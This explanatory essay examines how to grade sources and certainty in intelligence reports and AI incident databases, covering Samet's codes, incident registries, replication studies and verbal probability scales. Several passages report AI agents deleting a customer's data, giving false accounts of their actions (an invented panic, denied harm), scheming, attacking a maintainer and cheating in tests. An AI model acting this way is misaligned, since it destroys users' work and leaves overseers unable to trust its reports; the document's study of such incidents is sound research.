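A code also has to mean the same thing to the analyst who receives it as to the person who assigned it. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, tested 37 army captains near the end of an intelligence course, in two sessions two weeks apart. In one task, they imagined that the enemy would attack one of two camps. One report named camp X and another named camp Y, and the only other difference was their codes, for example A3 against C1. The captains chose the more likely target for 100 such pairs, where one report always had the better letter and the other had the better number. In a second task, they gave the probability that a report with each code was true.

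The captains gave more weight to the number than to the letter. They chose the report with the better number 72 per cent of the time in the first session and 78 per cent in the second. Dropping one step on the number scale lowered their probabilities about as much as dropping two letters. On average, they gave an A1 report a 96 per cent chance of being true, an E1 report 75 per cent, an A5 report 38 per cent and an E5 report 14 per cent.

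The captains gave E1 a probability 21 points lower than A1, which is odd. If independent sources have confirmed a claim, the bad record of one person who also reported it should hardly matter, and the two codes should get nearly the same probability. The captains may have doubted the confirmation, or let the source's reputation count against a claim that no longer depended on that source. Their probabilities also varied more for E1 than for any other code.

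The captains agreed much better on the order of the codes than on the percentage each one stood for. Some took "fairly reliable" to mean 40 per cent and others 80, and the range for "possibly true" was the same. Only ten treated the two scales as independent. Samet told the other 27 that a source was rated F ("cannot be judged") and asked what information rating the report probably had. They thought a 5 more than twice as likely as a 1, which shows that they were treating F as a bad rating.

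The vast majority of captains were also inconsistent at least some of the time. A captain who chose the A3 report over the C1 report, for example, should later have given A3 the higher probability. Kelly and colleagues report that in about a third of Samet's cases, the two answers conflicted or the captain gave both reports the same probability, which left the preference unclear.

Kelly and colleagues ran a larger test with 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and 175 members of the public in Canada and the United States. Each person saw six codes without reports. For each code, they used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how accurate, informative and trustworthy information with that code was likely to be, and how likely they would be to use it. Most of the useful comparisons were between mirror-image codes, such as A5 (better source) and E1 (better information).

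Analysts rated the information with the better letter as more trustworthy in all three mirror-image pairs, and the public did so in two, even though the question was about the information and not the source. On the other three measures, the only significant difference in nine comparisons of analysts' ratings was that they rated E1 slightly above A5 for accuracy. The public showed no significant differences on those measures. The captains' strong preference for the number therefore did not reappear. Kelly and colleagues suggest that Samet's more realistic reports may explain the difference. Given the trustworthiness result, a column headed "trust" in published ratings of AI incidents is likely to make readers think more about who made the claim than about how well other evidence supports it.

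Earlier experiments by Mandel and colleagues, with 57 participants in total, had suggested that mismatched codes are harder to use. When participants rated the same code twice, their answers were closer if the letter and number matched, as in A1 and E5, than if they clashed. Kelly and colleagues traced this to the scoring rule, which produced smaller errors for pairs of answers near the ends of the scale, where ratings of A1 and E5 tend to fall. With a new rule that mildly penalises extreme answers, errors were smallest for moderately mismatched codes such as A3. This was true in both of their new experiments and when they rescored Mandel's data, where the average error was 0.20 for moderately mismatched codes, 0.23 for A5 and E1, and 0.30 for matching codes.

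The new rule is also biased, in its case against extreme answers, so the fairest comparison is between codes that all attract middling answers. In Mandel's data, the error was 0.16 for C3, 0.21 for A5 and 0.24 for E1. This favours the original finding, but only the difference between C3 and E1 was significant, and Kelly and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive. The present evidence therefore doesn't justify graders avoiding E1 or A5 for fear of confusing readers.

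### Grading the sources of AI claims

The army's graders dealt mostly with one kind of source, their own patrols. The Replit story alone had a company, a customer and a piece of software as sources. The letters below are grades that someone following the definitions might give to typical claims.

| Source | Claim | Letter |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Our agent deleted the customer's data | B |
| Developer | The customer's settings caused it | D |
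| User with screenshots | The agent wrote this message | B |
| User with screenshots | The agent knew what it was doing | D |
| AI agent | I ran this command | C |
| AI agent | I ran it because I panicked | E |
| Anonymous employee | I read the failed test results | F |
| Anonymous employee | Managers hid them from the board | F |

A developer has the logs, so it is usually the best authority on what its system did, but even on that question an A would be generous. Anthropic's review of its test sessions in July 2026, for example, missed an incident that the company disclosed in September. A developer also has an interest in where the blame falls, so its account of the cause deserves a lower letter unless it is blaming itself, an exception that a letter fixed in advance can't allow for.

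An unaltered screenshot from a user is good evidence of what appeared on the screen, but not of why the agent acted as it did.

An AI agent usually has its recent commands in the text it is working from, so it can often report them correctly, but its explanations deserve a much lower letter grade, as the supposed panic showed. An agent's track record is easy to build, however. Samet describes reliability as an estimate of how often a source's reports turn out to be true, and most human informants never supply enough reports for a proper count. Researchers can give the same model a few hundred similar tasks and compare its accounts with the logs. The resulting grade would apply only to that version of the model on that kind of task. *Source Reliability Is Not a Property of the Source*, a newsletter article by The OSINTion for open-source investigators, explains that reliability changes as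 organisations get new leaders and individuals acquire new agendas. An AI product's reliability can also change overnight if its developer replaces the underlying model.

One letter per source therefore works badly when a source makes several kinds of claim. Samet suggested in 1975 that it might be worth keeping separate reliability ratings for different categories of information from a frequently used source. A stricter approach is to grade the support for each claim. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI agents that write software, sorts evidence into four groups, including "strong" evidence, which is a controlled comparison or similarly specific measurement of the claim itself, "directional" evidence, which supports a mechanism or the direction of an effect, and "corroborating" evidence, which consists of case reports and the like. The reviewers lowered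 six grades because the source had demonstrated a hazard but not the remedy that the claim was about. A paper can show convincingly that agents delete databases without giving good evidence for the fix it proposes. Grading this way takes more work, since one source may need a dozen grades.

### Should a new source get an F?

Under a strict reading of the standards, a source's letter rating depends on its history. *Source Reliability*, a manual for analysts of computer threats, follows this reading. It rates anonymous social media accounts and first-time sources F until they have a track record, while government advisories with named authors typically qualify for A or B.

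Rating a new source F at least avoids inventing a reputation for it. But most people who report an AI incident do so only once, so a database that gave every new source an F would have a column of Fs as uninformative as the army's column of B2s. Readers may also mistake F for a low grade, as Samet's captains did. The problem would be worst for the most valuable warnings. The first person to notice a new kind of failure has no record, and nobody else has information on the subject, so the report would be coded F6, the same as an idle rumour.

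F means there is no basis for evaluating the source, but a grader often has some basis even when the source has no record. Suppose an employee of an AI company tells a reporter that a model failed a safety test. If the reporter has confirmed where the employee works and has read the test results, the reader knows something about the employee's access and can ask what the employee stands to gain. An anonymous account that posts the same claim gives the reader no such basis, yet both sources would get an F for lacking a record. Samet thought that F and 6 gave graders an "easy way out" of difficult evaluations. It makes more sense to reserve F for the anonymous account, judge the employee on access and interest, and state that the employee has no record.

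A second letter may help when the employee speaks through a newspaper, because a careful newspaper can accurately quote an employee who is wrong. OpenCTI, a program for storing and sharing information about computer attacks, lets organisations make the same distinction. Its *Reliability and Confidence* explains that an organisation that receives a report through a provider can set the reliability of the report's original author separately.

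### Two scales, one scale or a written description

The best argument for two scales is that each rating can be corrected without changing the other. If a source turns out to be a fabricator, the people who maintain a database can lower the source rating on all of its reports and keep the information rating of any claim that others have confirmed. With a single combined rating, they couldn't tell which claims had lost their support. Two scales can also describe cases like the Replit agent, an unreliable source that was right about the main fact.

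However, the army's graders rarely rated the source and the information differently, and 24 of Samet's 37 captains said they could not truly make the two judgements independently. A simpler version might work better. Icard reports evidence that graders tend to think in three levels rather than six, and has proposed a grid that describes the source as honest, imprecise or dishonest and the content as true, indeterminate or false, with a description for each of the nine combinations. But "dishonest" poorly describes a program that generates a false statement about backups, and the reader is often still trying to find out whether the content is true.

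Samet preferred a single scale giving the numerical likelihood that a report is true, based on the source, any confirming reports and the situation. The source's record would stay on file for people who manage sources. Only two of the captains said they would rather know the source's grade than the information's, and 21 favoured replacing the pair with one scale. A number also means the same in every language, and a computer can combine it with other numbers. OpenCTI's designers judged that most teams do not need both grades, so they merged credibility into a single confidence level from 0 to 100 and left reliability as an optional addition.

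Samet recognised that graders might not be able to produce well-calibrated numbers, even with training. A single number also doesn't show the reasons behind it. A rating of 60 per cent could describe an excellent source with an implausible story or a doubtful source with a plausible one, and the reader would check each differently. Ministers who had read that the mobile plants were 90 per cent likely to exist would have had no more reason to ask about Curveball than the ministers who read "high confidence".

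American intelligence analysts have to describe properly, in writing, the quality and credibility of their underlying sources, data and methods. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* lists this as the first of the nine standards of analytic tradecraft in Directive 203. For the employee in the example, a database editor could write: *A current employee, whose job the reporter has confirmed, read the test results but was not at the meeting where managers discussed them.* The reader learns how the source knows one claim and why the source is weaker on the other, without looking up a code.

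Describing a source in a sentence takes time, though, and the army's officers left off even a letter and a number when the paper had no box for them. Two editors may also describe the same source differently, and a researcher with 1,600 incident records cannot easily sort them by prose. OpenCTI partly addresses these problems with an optional scale that records how the source came to know something. Information is "witnessed" if the source observed it, "deduced" if it follows logically from other information the source assumes is true, "induced" if it rests on similar cases, and "told" if the source is passing it on unchecked. By this scale, Lemkin witnessed the agent's message and was told about the panic. Often only the source can say whether he or she was there, so OpenCTI goes too far in describing the scale as fully objective.

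Whether to rate sources by letter depends on how often the same sources report. A security team that receives thousands of reports from a few dozen suppliers can learn their records, and its analysts see the codes every day, so letters are worth using. An incident database usually receives only one report from each source, and most of its readers have never seen the code. It should replace the letter with a written description of the source, collected in a required field on the submission form, and a term from a fixed list for how the source knew. It can keep the number if its editors print the definition beside it and give a 1 only after checking that the confirming sources did not learn the claim from one another.

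## What an AI incident record asserts, and how well it is established

An incident record usually claims that an event took place, that an AI system played a part in it, and that somebody was harmed, and it may also claim a cause. The evidence for some of these claims can be much stronger than for others. In the Replit case, the deletion was soon beyond dispute, the cause remained uncertain, and the claim of permanent loss was false.

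### Alleged, admitted, found or contradicted

Atherton and McGregor's guide for editors of the AI Incident Database bases the wording of a record on the state of the evidence. Its instructions in effect distinguish four such states.

| State | What has happened | What editors do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged | Somebody has made the claim, in the press or in a lawsuit | Write "allegedly", "reportedly" or "purportedly" | The Replit deletion on 18 July 2025, when only Lemkin had described it |
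| Admitted | The company or institution accepts that the event happened | State the admitted event as fact, but stay cautious about disputed causes or harm | The same deletion after Masad's post of 20 July |
| Officially found | A court or regulator has ruled on it | State the finding and, where useful, name the body | Air Canada's liability for wrong advice from its website chatbot, which a Canadian tribunal found in 2024 |
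| Contradicted | Later evidence undermines a central claim | Revise the record, or reclassify or remove it | The US Air Force's simulated drone test, which never took place |

A company's denial is not enough to move a claim into the last row, because the company has an interest in denying it. A settlement doesn't move a claim either, and if the company admits nothing, editors go on writing "allegedly". An official finding is usually the firmest support, but it covers only the question the court or regulator had to answer. The Canadian tribunal decided whether the airline owed a customer money without having to establish why the chatbot had given the wrong advice.

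Atherton and McGregor also rank the sources an editor may base a new record on. Court filings, regulators' notices and company disclosures come first, then independent reporting with clear sourcing, then specialist or local reports with unique facts. First-hand social media posts come last, and an editor may use one only if it is the sole direct evidence. Replit's disclosure would therefore rank above Lemkin's posts, although Atherton and McGregor warn that institutions tend to protect themselves on questions of responsibility.

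The wording rules have two weaknesses. First, "allegedly" and "reportedly" cover everything from one anonymous complaint to a lawsuit with hundreds of pages of exhibits, so a reader learns that the matter is unsettled but not how good the evidence is. Second, the state of the evidence appears only in the prose and has no separate field, so a researcher who wants only the admitted incidents has to read the records one by one. The existing field names don't show which incidents are admitted, since the database labels the company behind a system its "alleged developer" even when the company has said that the system is its own.

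Removing a contradicted record keeps it out of the counts, but a reader who sees the claim elsewhere and looks it up will find nothing. The American agencies had a similar problem when the notice about a fabricator did not accompany his report. The Agent Incident Registry, a catalogue of failures and attacks involving AI agents, gives each record a permanent identifier. Kumar and colleagues, who built it, kept two records that turned out not to involve AI and labelled them accordingly. A database could also keep and label contradicted records, leaving them out of its totals while still warning readers.

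### Harm that happened and harm shown to be possible

How well an event is established doesn't depend on whether it harmed anyone. The researchers who made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data in June 2025 had no victim to report, but they had good evidence that the attack worked, arguably better than Lemkin's screenshots, because they ran the test themselves.

The AI Incident Database files a danger of this kind as an "issue" and reserves "incident" for harm and near harm. Near harm means something outside the system prevented the damage. If a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, editors record near harm. If the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, they usually don't, because its safeguard worked. An optional classification scheme in the database also separates harm that has occurred from harm that may occur, but it covered only 214 of just over 750 incidents when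 Paeth and colleagues wrote in 2024.

Laws also differ on this point. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) reports that the European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident mainly by harm that has happened. California's law on frontier models, the most capable ones, also counts cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. A company could therefore have to report an event in California that would not qualify as a serious incident in the EU.

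How an event became public doesn't determine whether it caused harm. Kumar and colleagues record realised harm only where a real person or organisation suffered a real consequence. One research demonstration in 2026 met this criterion because the code ran on the computers of 16 people who had not agreed to take part.

Combining harmful incidents from ordinary use with researchers' demonstrations would mislead anyone trying to prevent the next incident. Wang and colleagues, whose ROGUE-AI project rebuilds reported incidents offline, sorted 199 incidents involving AI agents. Of the 72 that caused harm in ordinary use, 62 had no attacker. Of the 89 that researchers had demonstrated on commercial products, 88 involved one. A security team that read only the demonstrations would prepare for attackers, but most of the damage came from agents that deleted the wrong thing or had more authority than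 they needed.

### What "confidence" refers to

Some registries attach a confidence rating to each record, which readers may well take to mean confidence that the event happened.

The AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) uses a language model to classify incidents from the AI Incident Database, 1,600 of them according to MIT's *How is AI harming us?*. The model assigns each incident a type of risk and a cause, and scores the severity of ten kinds of harm. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) explains that the tool's confidence rating reflects whether the reports contained enough information to classify the incident reliably. The tool does not check whether the reports are true, so a detailed but false story, such as the one about the Air Force drone, could get a higher rating than a true incident that a newspaper covered in two sentences.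 MIT accurately calls the rating "classification confidence" in one place, but in another calls it "information quality/confidence in analysis", which is easier to misread.

The classifications are uncertain. Mylius's spot checks in 2025 suggested that about 20 per cent of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers separately classified the same ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the level of agreement between the two reviewers on all five classifications after the researchers revised its instructions. But that level was low for severity, and the researchers had improved the instructions using the same ten incidents. They had also told the reviewers to rely only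 on the reports, so the exercise tested whether people and models draw the same conclusions from a text.

In the Agent Incident Registry, the confidence grade describes how close the source is to the event. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source and found 602 candidates, then merged 115 duplicates to leave 487 records. They admitted a record only if they could retrieve a source and quote it word for word, and they preferred the company, researcher, court or regulator that first made the claim. They graded 457 records high confidence. The other 30 got a medium grade, which the registry uses when the original source is unavailable and a secondary report is used instead. They set aside 52 leads without a retrievable source and left them out of every statistic.

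This procedure is careful, but its result mostly describes where a claim came from. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a quotation shows that a source made a claim but does not confirm every detail. A company's false account of its own product could therefore receive a high grade. Both registries would mislead fewer readers if they replaced "confidence" with a plain description, such as "enough detail to classify" at MIT and "original source" or "secondary source" in the other registry.

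### Why 24 per cent is not a failure rate

Kumar and colleagues found realised harm in 81 (24 per cent) of the 336 records in which a generative AI system had itself acted. This is a share of records, so someone who saw it in a headline might wrongly conclude that AI agents cause harm about a quarter of the time.

Calculating a failure rate would require the number of times people used agents, including the times when nothing went wrong, which nobody reports. The 336 are public disclosures, so the 24 per cent depends on what people choose to disclose. In the full registry, 202 records describe attacks in the wild or failures without an attacker, and 179 of them involved harm. The other 285 describe researchers' demonstrations and responsibly disclosed vulnerabilities, and only 5 of them involved harm. If researchers published another hundred harmless demonstrations, the 24 per cent would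 fall to 19 without any agent becoming safer.

The usual 95 per cent interval around the figure is 20 to 29 per cent. It treats the 336 records as independent draws, but many were not. One research website, embracethered.com, is the first source for 75 of the records, none of which involved realised harm.

To allow for records that share a source, Kumar and colleagues grouped the records by the website where they first appeared. They then drew whole groups at random, with replacement, 10,000 times and recalculated the share for each draw. The share varies between draws partly because it is low when the large website is drawn twice and high when it is missed. The interval widened to between 15 and 38 per cent, about what 50 unrelated records would produce, because records that share a source add less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Excluding the ten largest websites raises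 the share to 40 per cent.

Even the wider interval describes only how much the share varies within this collection, and it may be too narrow for that because records from different websites may concern the same campaign or research programme. Kumar and colleagues also disclose that their employer sells security products for AI agents. The second person who checked the labels could see the first person's decisions, so they have no measure of how often two people would independently have labelled a record the same way.

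### Counting posts and screenshots

Many failures of AI agents never reach a newspaper. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched X for one kind, scheming, on behalf of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that the system's users or developers did not intend. From October 2025 to March 2026 they collected about 3.4 million posts that mentioned AI and contained an image or a link to a chat. One language model discarded the clearly irrelevant posts, which left 183,420, and a second scored the rest from 0 to 9 for the strength of the evidence. Of these, 895 scored 5 or more, and merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents.

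A score of 5 means the post contains clear evidence of behaviour that looks covert or contrary to the user's wishes, and an innocent explanation is less plausible. But the evidence may be partial, the behaviour may be minor, or the post's credibility may be in some doubt. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5. A threshold of 6 would have left 182 incidents, and a threshold of 7 only 30. The researchers call all 698 incidents "scheming-related", because an agent that openly ignores an instruction counts even if it conceals nothing.

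Only one incident scored 8, the blog post in which an AI agent attacked the matplotlib maintainer Scott Shambaugh. It is also one of the best documented, because Shambaugh published his own account and the agent's owner later released the instructions the agent had been running on.

Most of the other posts rest on a screenshot, which anyone with an image editor can alter. Shaffer Shane and colleagues prefer links to a chat on the developer's own website, which users cannot alter. For screenshots, they relied mainly on instructing the scoring model to mark down jokes, promotions and implausible stories, which should catch careless fakes more often than skilful ones. Even an unaltered screenshot may omit the instructions that led to the behaviour. Some incidents also depend on an agent's confession, such as one that it had recommended a design out of a "control bias". Such accounts can be as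 unreliable as the Replit agent's was. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the final message from Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in 77 of the 136 sessions in which the model had caused harm.

To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts, and their agreement was 0.70 on the same kind of scale as MIT's. Claude Opus 4.6, the model used for scoring, reached 0.77 against the experts' combined judgement. This is good evidence that the model applies the scoring rules much as an expert would. However, a trial on 52 posts cannot detect a low error rate, which matters because the model had to pick out a few hundred cases from 183,420 posts. If it wrongly gave a 5 to one irrelevant post in 400, it would produce about 460 false reports, about half of the 895.

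The trend is better supported than the total. Monthly incidents rose nearly fivefold, from 65 to 319, while the number of posts that passed the first model rose only 1.7-fold. If false reports were the main explanation, the two should have grown at about the same pace. The increase could still come from wider use of agents, more capable agents or people posting better evidence, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues do not claim to separate these causes. Their study gives good support to the more modest conclusion that some behaviours previously seen only in experiments also occur in ordinary use.

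METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a much shorter list. In mid-2026 it had 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. The evidence is often better. METR saw 18 of the cases in its own tests of models' capabilities and has the transcripts. Another 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, 3 from an OpenAI blog post and 2 from companies that METR does not name. In the terms used above, most of the cases are admitted, and many happened in tests, where the behaviour was real but harmed no one.

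The list can't be used to compare companies. Anthropic supplies nearly half of the cases because it published them, and a company that published nothing would not appear. METR also chose its own 18 cases as the most interesting of more than 100 cases of cheating. It reports that no agent on the list took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase evidence from its logs. This is reassuring only about these 44 cases, because an agent that had erased its traces would be the least likely to be listed. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or catch.

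### Asking reporters how certain they are

Sidhu and colleagues propose that an initial incident report should require the people filing it to mark each entry as known, estimated or unknown.

The proposal suits laws with short deadlines. The EU's AI Act gives companies two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen for other serious incidents, so they will often have to report before they understand the cause.

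The existing official forms partly allow for this. On the European Commission's template for serious incidents, reporters give the "likely cause" and leave the definitive one to a final report. Under the OECD's reporting framework, they state whether the AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor. This describes the system's role, and a reporter could be completely certain of it or guessing. Sidhu and colleagues compare the two forms on dates, systems, causes and impact, and mention no question in either about how certain the reporter is. They point out that the Commission's form does not make clear whether a month and year are enough when the exact date is unknown.

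An explicit "unknown" keeps readers from mistaking missing information for a finding. For 390 of the 487 cases in the Agent Incident Registry, the sources do not describe how safeguards performed. If Kumar and colleagues had recorded these as "no safeguard", four-fifths of the incidents would appear to have happened without any protection.

"Known" is more of a problem because it records what the reporter believes. On 18 July 2025, Lemkin might well have marked his data loss as permanent and known, since the agent had told him a rollback was impossible. If the form had also included a field like OpenCTI's for how the source knew, he would have had to enter "told", and an editor could then have treated the loss as unconfirmed.

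### Testing the cause that a report blames

Incident databases mostly collect what others have written. Wang and colleagues also checked 253 reported incidents against the most detailed source available, such as a company's postmortem, a security advisory or the victim's own account. AI agents did most of the checking, and a person decided the cases where the agents could not confirm a source.

| Result of the check | Incidents |
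|---|---|
| Confirmed as recorded | 168 |
| Confirmed after a correction, usually to a number, date or model name | 76 |
| Contradicted by the source | 2 |
| Unconfirmed | 7 |

According to a headline in one of the two contradicted cases, an AI agent deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error. Nearly a third of the records had at least one problem, but fewer than one in a hundred had a central claim that turned out to be false. For incidents of this kind, readers have more reason to trust a record's central claim than its details.

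Confirming that an event happened doesn't confirm its cause, so Wang and colleagues built offline replications of 96 of the incidents, 108 replications in all. Each has two versions. One contains the hazard that the report blames, such as the shared database in the Replit case, and the *matched control* lacks only that hazard. The effect of the hazard on a given model is

τ = P(h | do(H)) − P(h | do(not H))

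where h is the harm and H the hazard. The first term is the probability of harm when the experimenter puts the hazard in place, and the second is the probability when the experimenter takes it out. The "do" marks the difference between setting a condition and merely observing it. For the Replit replication, τ is about one half minus zero, or 0.5.

Subtracting the control's harm rate makes this evidence about a cause. If the task itself leads agents to delete data about as often in the control, τ will be close to zero however often the harm occurs. The estimate holds only if an agent can reach the hazard, the harm cannot happen without the hazard, and the two versions differ in nothing else. A program decides whether harm occurred by inspecting the files and records after the session, so an agent's false report of its actions cannot affect the result.

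Wang and colleagues report that they reproduced the harm in 89 per cent of the replications, counting a replication as reproduced if a model caused the harm even once. In the main runs, which used five current models, 32 replications showed a statistically clear effect, 23 caused some harm without a clear effect, 51 caused none, and 2 had no usable control. Of the 51 that caused none, 23 produced the harm with older or weaker models, and another 16 did so after changes such as giving the agent more turns or restoring a product detail that the report had left out. The 89 per cent is therefore a fair measure of how many reports describe something that can happen, but current models caused the harm in only about half of the replications in the main runs.

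A successful replication shows that the hazard can produce the harm, but it does not establish what happened in the original event. Similarly, a fire test can show that a dropped cigarette can set a sofa alight without showing that a cigarette started a particular fire. The original agent may have run on a different model, with instructions and an earlier conversation that nobody published. The agent's surroundings can also change the outcome. When Wang and colleagues ran the Replit replication on two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, both asked for permission because of the code freeze, and neither deleted anything in three sessions each.

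The results also depend heavily on how someone fills the gaps in a report. As a check, another model rebuilt 11 of the incidents without seeing the first versions. The two sets produced harm about equally often overall, but the two versions of an incident agreed on whether it repeated in only 6 of the 11 cases.

Failure to reproduce an incident is even weaker evidence. In the 12 incidents that nobody could reproduce, the harm often came at the end of a long session that the report did not describe. When an agent caused no harm in 15 sessions, the true rate of harm for that replication could still be as high as about 20 per cent. The best remedy is for the original reports to include the model and its version, its instructions and the steps that led up to the harmful action.

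### The outages of November 2026

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The outages drew attention to AI. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (2026) that the government and the companies had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft said that its outage did not stem from AI.

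Nobody disputes that the outages happened. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to look for a serious consequence, such as an interruption to emergency care, and not to count an outage as an incident merely because thousands of people complained. The grounding of flights would surely count as a serious consequence. But a record also needs evidence that an AI system helped to cause the event, and there was none for the grounding. Microsoft sells AI products, so it had an interest in denying a link, but editors still have no evidence on which to base a record.

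The NSA's outage is a closer case. The US director of national intelligence attributed it to the rush to patch security flaws that AI had found. Atherton and McGregor's practical test is whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Taken literally, the test makes this an AI incident, because without AI there would have been fewer flaws to patch and less hurry. By the same reasoning, almost any botched update in the autumn of 2026 could qualify. The guide also excludes events to which AI is merely adjacent, and that reading fits better here because the AI tools did what their users wanted and the failure came when people applied the patches. An editor could file the general danger of hurried patching as an issue.

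No single state fits the whole cluster, or even this one outage, so the editor should give each claim its own. For the NSA, that might read: *Outage: occurred. Cause: hurried patching, according to the director of national intelligence. Role of AI: AI had found the flaws; no evidence that an AI system caused the failure directly.*

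## Likelihood in words and in numbers

Incident records mostly describe events that have already happened, but other AI reports often include forecasts or judgments about unsettled questions. Their writers need to tell readers how likely these claims are to be true, and most use a word such as "likely" or "possible". Readers disagree widely about what these words mean, and so do writers.

### Sherman Kent and the "serious possibility"

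In March 1951 the American intelligence agencies called an attack on Yugoslavia that year by the Soviet Union and its allies "a serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, a founder of the CIA office that had produced the estimate, what odds the phrase stood for. As Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), he answered 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

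Kent then asked his colleagues on the board that had approved the wording what odds they had in mind. The lowest answer was 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20. Moving a reader from the lowest to the highest would take two independent reports as strong as those in the earlier example of Bayes' rule. This was the office's twenty-ninth estimate, and Kent wondered whether the board had spent five months agreeing on wording but not on the judgements behind it.

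Kent and a colleague tried to fix the meanings of the words. They first gave odds to eleven phrases, but concluded that the evidence could not support such fine distinctions and that the phrases could not convey them. They then started from the numbers and made a table with only five levels: "almost certain" (about 93 per cent), "probable" (75), "chances about even" (50), "probably not" (30) and "almost certainly not" (7), give or take 5 to 12 percentage points depending on the level.

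Kent reserved "possible" for important matters that were neither certain nor impossible but whose odds nobody could estimate. He wanted writers never to put an adjective in front of it. He therefore disliked the Admiralty Code's use of "possibly true" for the middle of its number scale. He also objected to "reportedly" without further explanation, because an intelligence office receives reports ranging from almost certainly true to almost certainly nonsense.

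Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", thought that fixed definitions gave language a false precision. They wanted to keep phrases such as "may well", which suggest odds without stating them. They also argued that many readers are poets too, and will miss a precise meaning however carefully the writer expresses it. Kent agreed that many readers do this, but he deplored it.

A survey in the same period gave each side some support. Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, asked 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers to put a percentage on 41 expressions. Among the analysts, 90 per cent placed "probably" within ten points of 75, the most common answer. For "serious possibility", only 49 per cent came within ten points of the most common answer, and answers ranged from about 25 to 95. At least a fifth of respondents refused to give a number for "reportedly".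 Policy officers tended to assign lower probabilities than analysts did, so decision-makers were likely to be less alarmed than the writers intended.

### Three official scales

Kent never persuaded the agencies to adopt a single vocabulary for likelihood. US intelligence agencies now have one in Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), which sets out seven levels of likelihood with a percentage range for each. Analysts may use a second set of synonyms, such as "probable" for "likely", but if they mix the two sets they must tell readers that the terms mean the same thing. They must also not state a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence.

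The United Nations' climate panel (the IPCC) and the British intelligence agencies have their own scales. The table matches these scales to the American steps and gives their terms where the wording differs.

| Directive 203 term | Directive 203 | IPCC | British yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | 0–1% (exceptionally unlikely) | 0–5% (remote chance) |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% | 10–20% (highly unlikely) |
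| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | 33–66% (about as likely as not) | 40–50% (realistic possibility) |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% | 80–90% (highly likely) |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | 99–100% (virtually certain) | 95–100% |

An American intelligence analyst would call an event with a 60 per cent chance "likely", while a climate scientist would call it "about as likely as not". At 85 per cent, the analyst would write "very likely" and the scientist only "likely". A reader who learned one scale would misread a report written on another without noticing.

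The IPCC's ranges overlap because each runs to the end of the scale. "Likely" means a chance of 66 to 100 per cent, so it includes anything "very likely", which means 90 to 100 per cent. But a reader who sees "likely" from a scientist who could have written "very likely" will naturally conclude that the chance is below 90 per cent. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) note in *Verbal probabilities* that it is not intuitive for "likely" to cover the whole range up to 100. The British scale, by contrast, leaves gaps between its ranges, so an analyst who thinks the chance is 37 per cent has to move the estimate to fit a word.

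### What readers make of a scale

A published scale works only if readers look at it. Budescu and colleagues showed people sentences from IPCC reports, such as one calling more frequent heat waves "very likely", and asked what numbers the writers meant. One group could open the IPCC's table of definitions through a link, while another saw the numerical range in brackets after the word. According to Wintle and colleagues, answers agreed with the IPCC's meaning 27 per cent of the time with the link and 40 per cent with the brackets. People opened the linked table only about one time in eight.

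Wintle and colleagues repeated the comparison using the ranges in Directive 203, which don't overlap as the IPCC's do. They randomly divided 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian, into four groups. All read the same eight sentences from American intelligence reports. One group saw the range for each likelihood word in brackets, one saw it in a box that appeared when they moved the mouse over the word, one could find it in a linked table, and one wasn't given it. For each sentence, participants gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the likelihood the writer meant.

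The researchers measured agreement by how far each participant's range overlapped the official one:

overlap = (points that both ranges cover) ÷ (points from the lowest end of either range to the highest end of either)

Suppose a participant thinks "very unlikely" means 1 to 15 per cent, while the directive's range is 5 to 20. The two ranges share 10 points (5 to 15) and together span 19 (1 to 20), so the overlap is 10 divided by 19, or 52.6 per cent. If the ranges do not meet, the numerator is the size of the gap with a minus sign, so a participant who answered 30 to 40 would score minus 10 divided by 35, or about minus 29 per cent.

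| Format | Average overlap | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Word only | 32% | 59% |
| Linked table | 39% | 64% |
| Mouse-over box | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

Slightly under half of the people offered a table or a box looked at it, even though the instructions mentioned it. Among those who did, the overlap was still only 44 per cent with the table and 49 per cent with the box. "Unlikely" caused the most trouble, and negative words generally produced more varied answers than positive ones.

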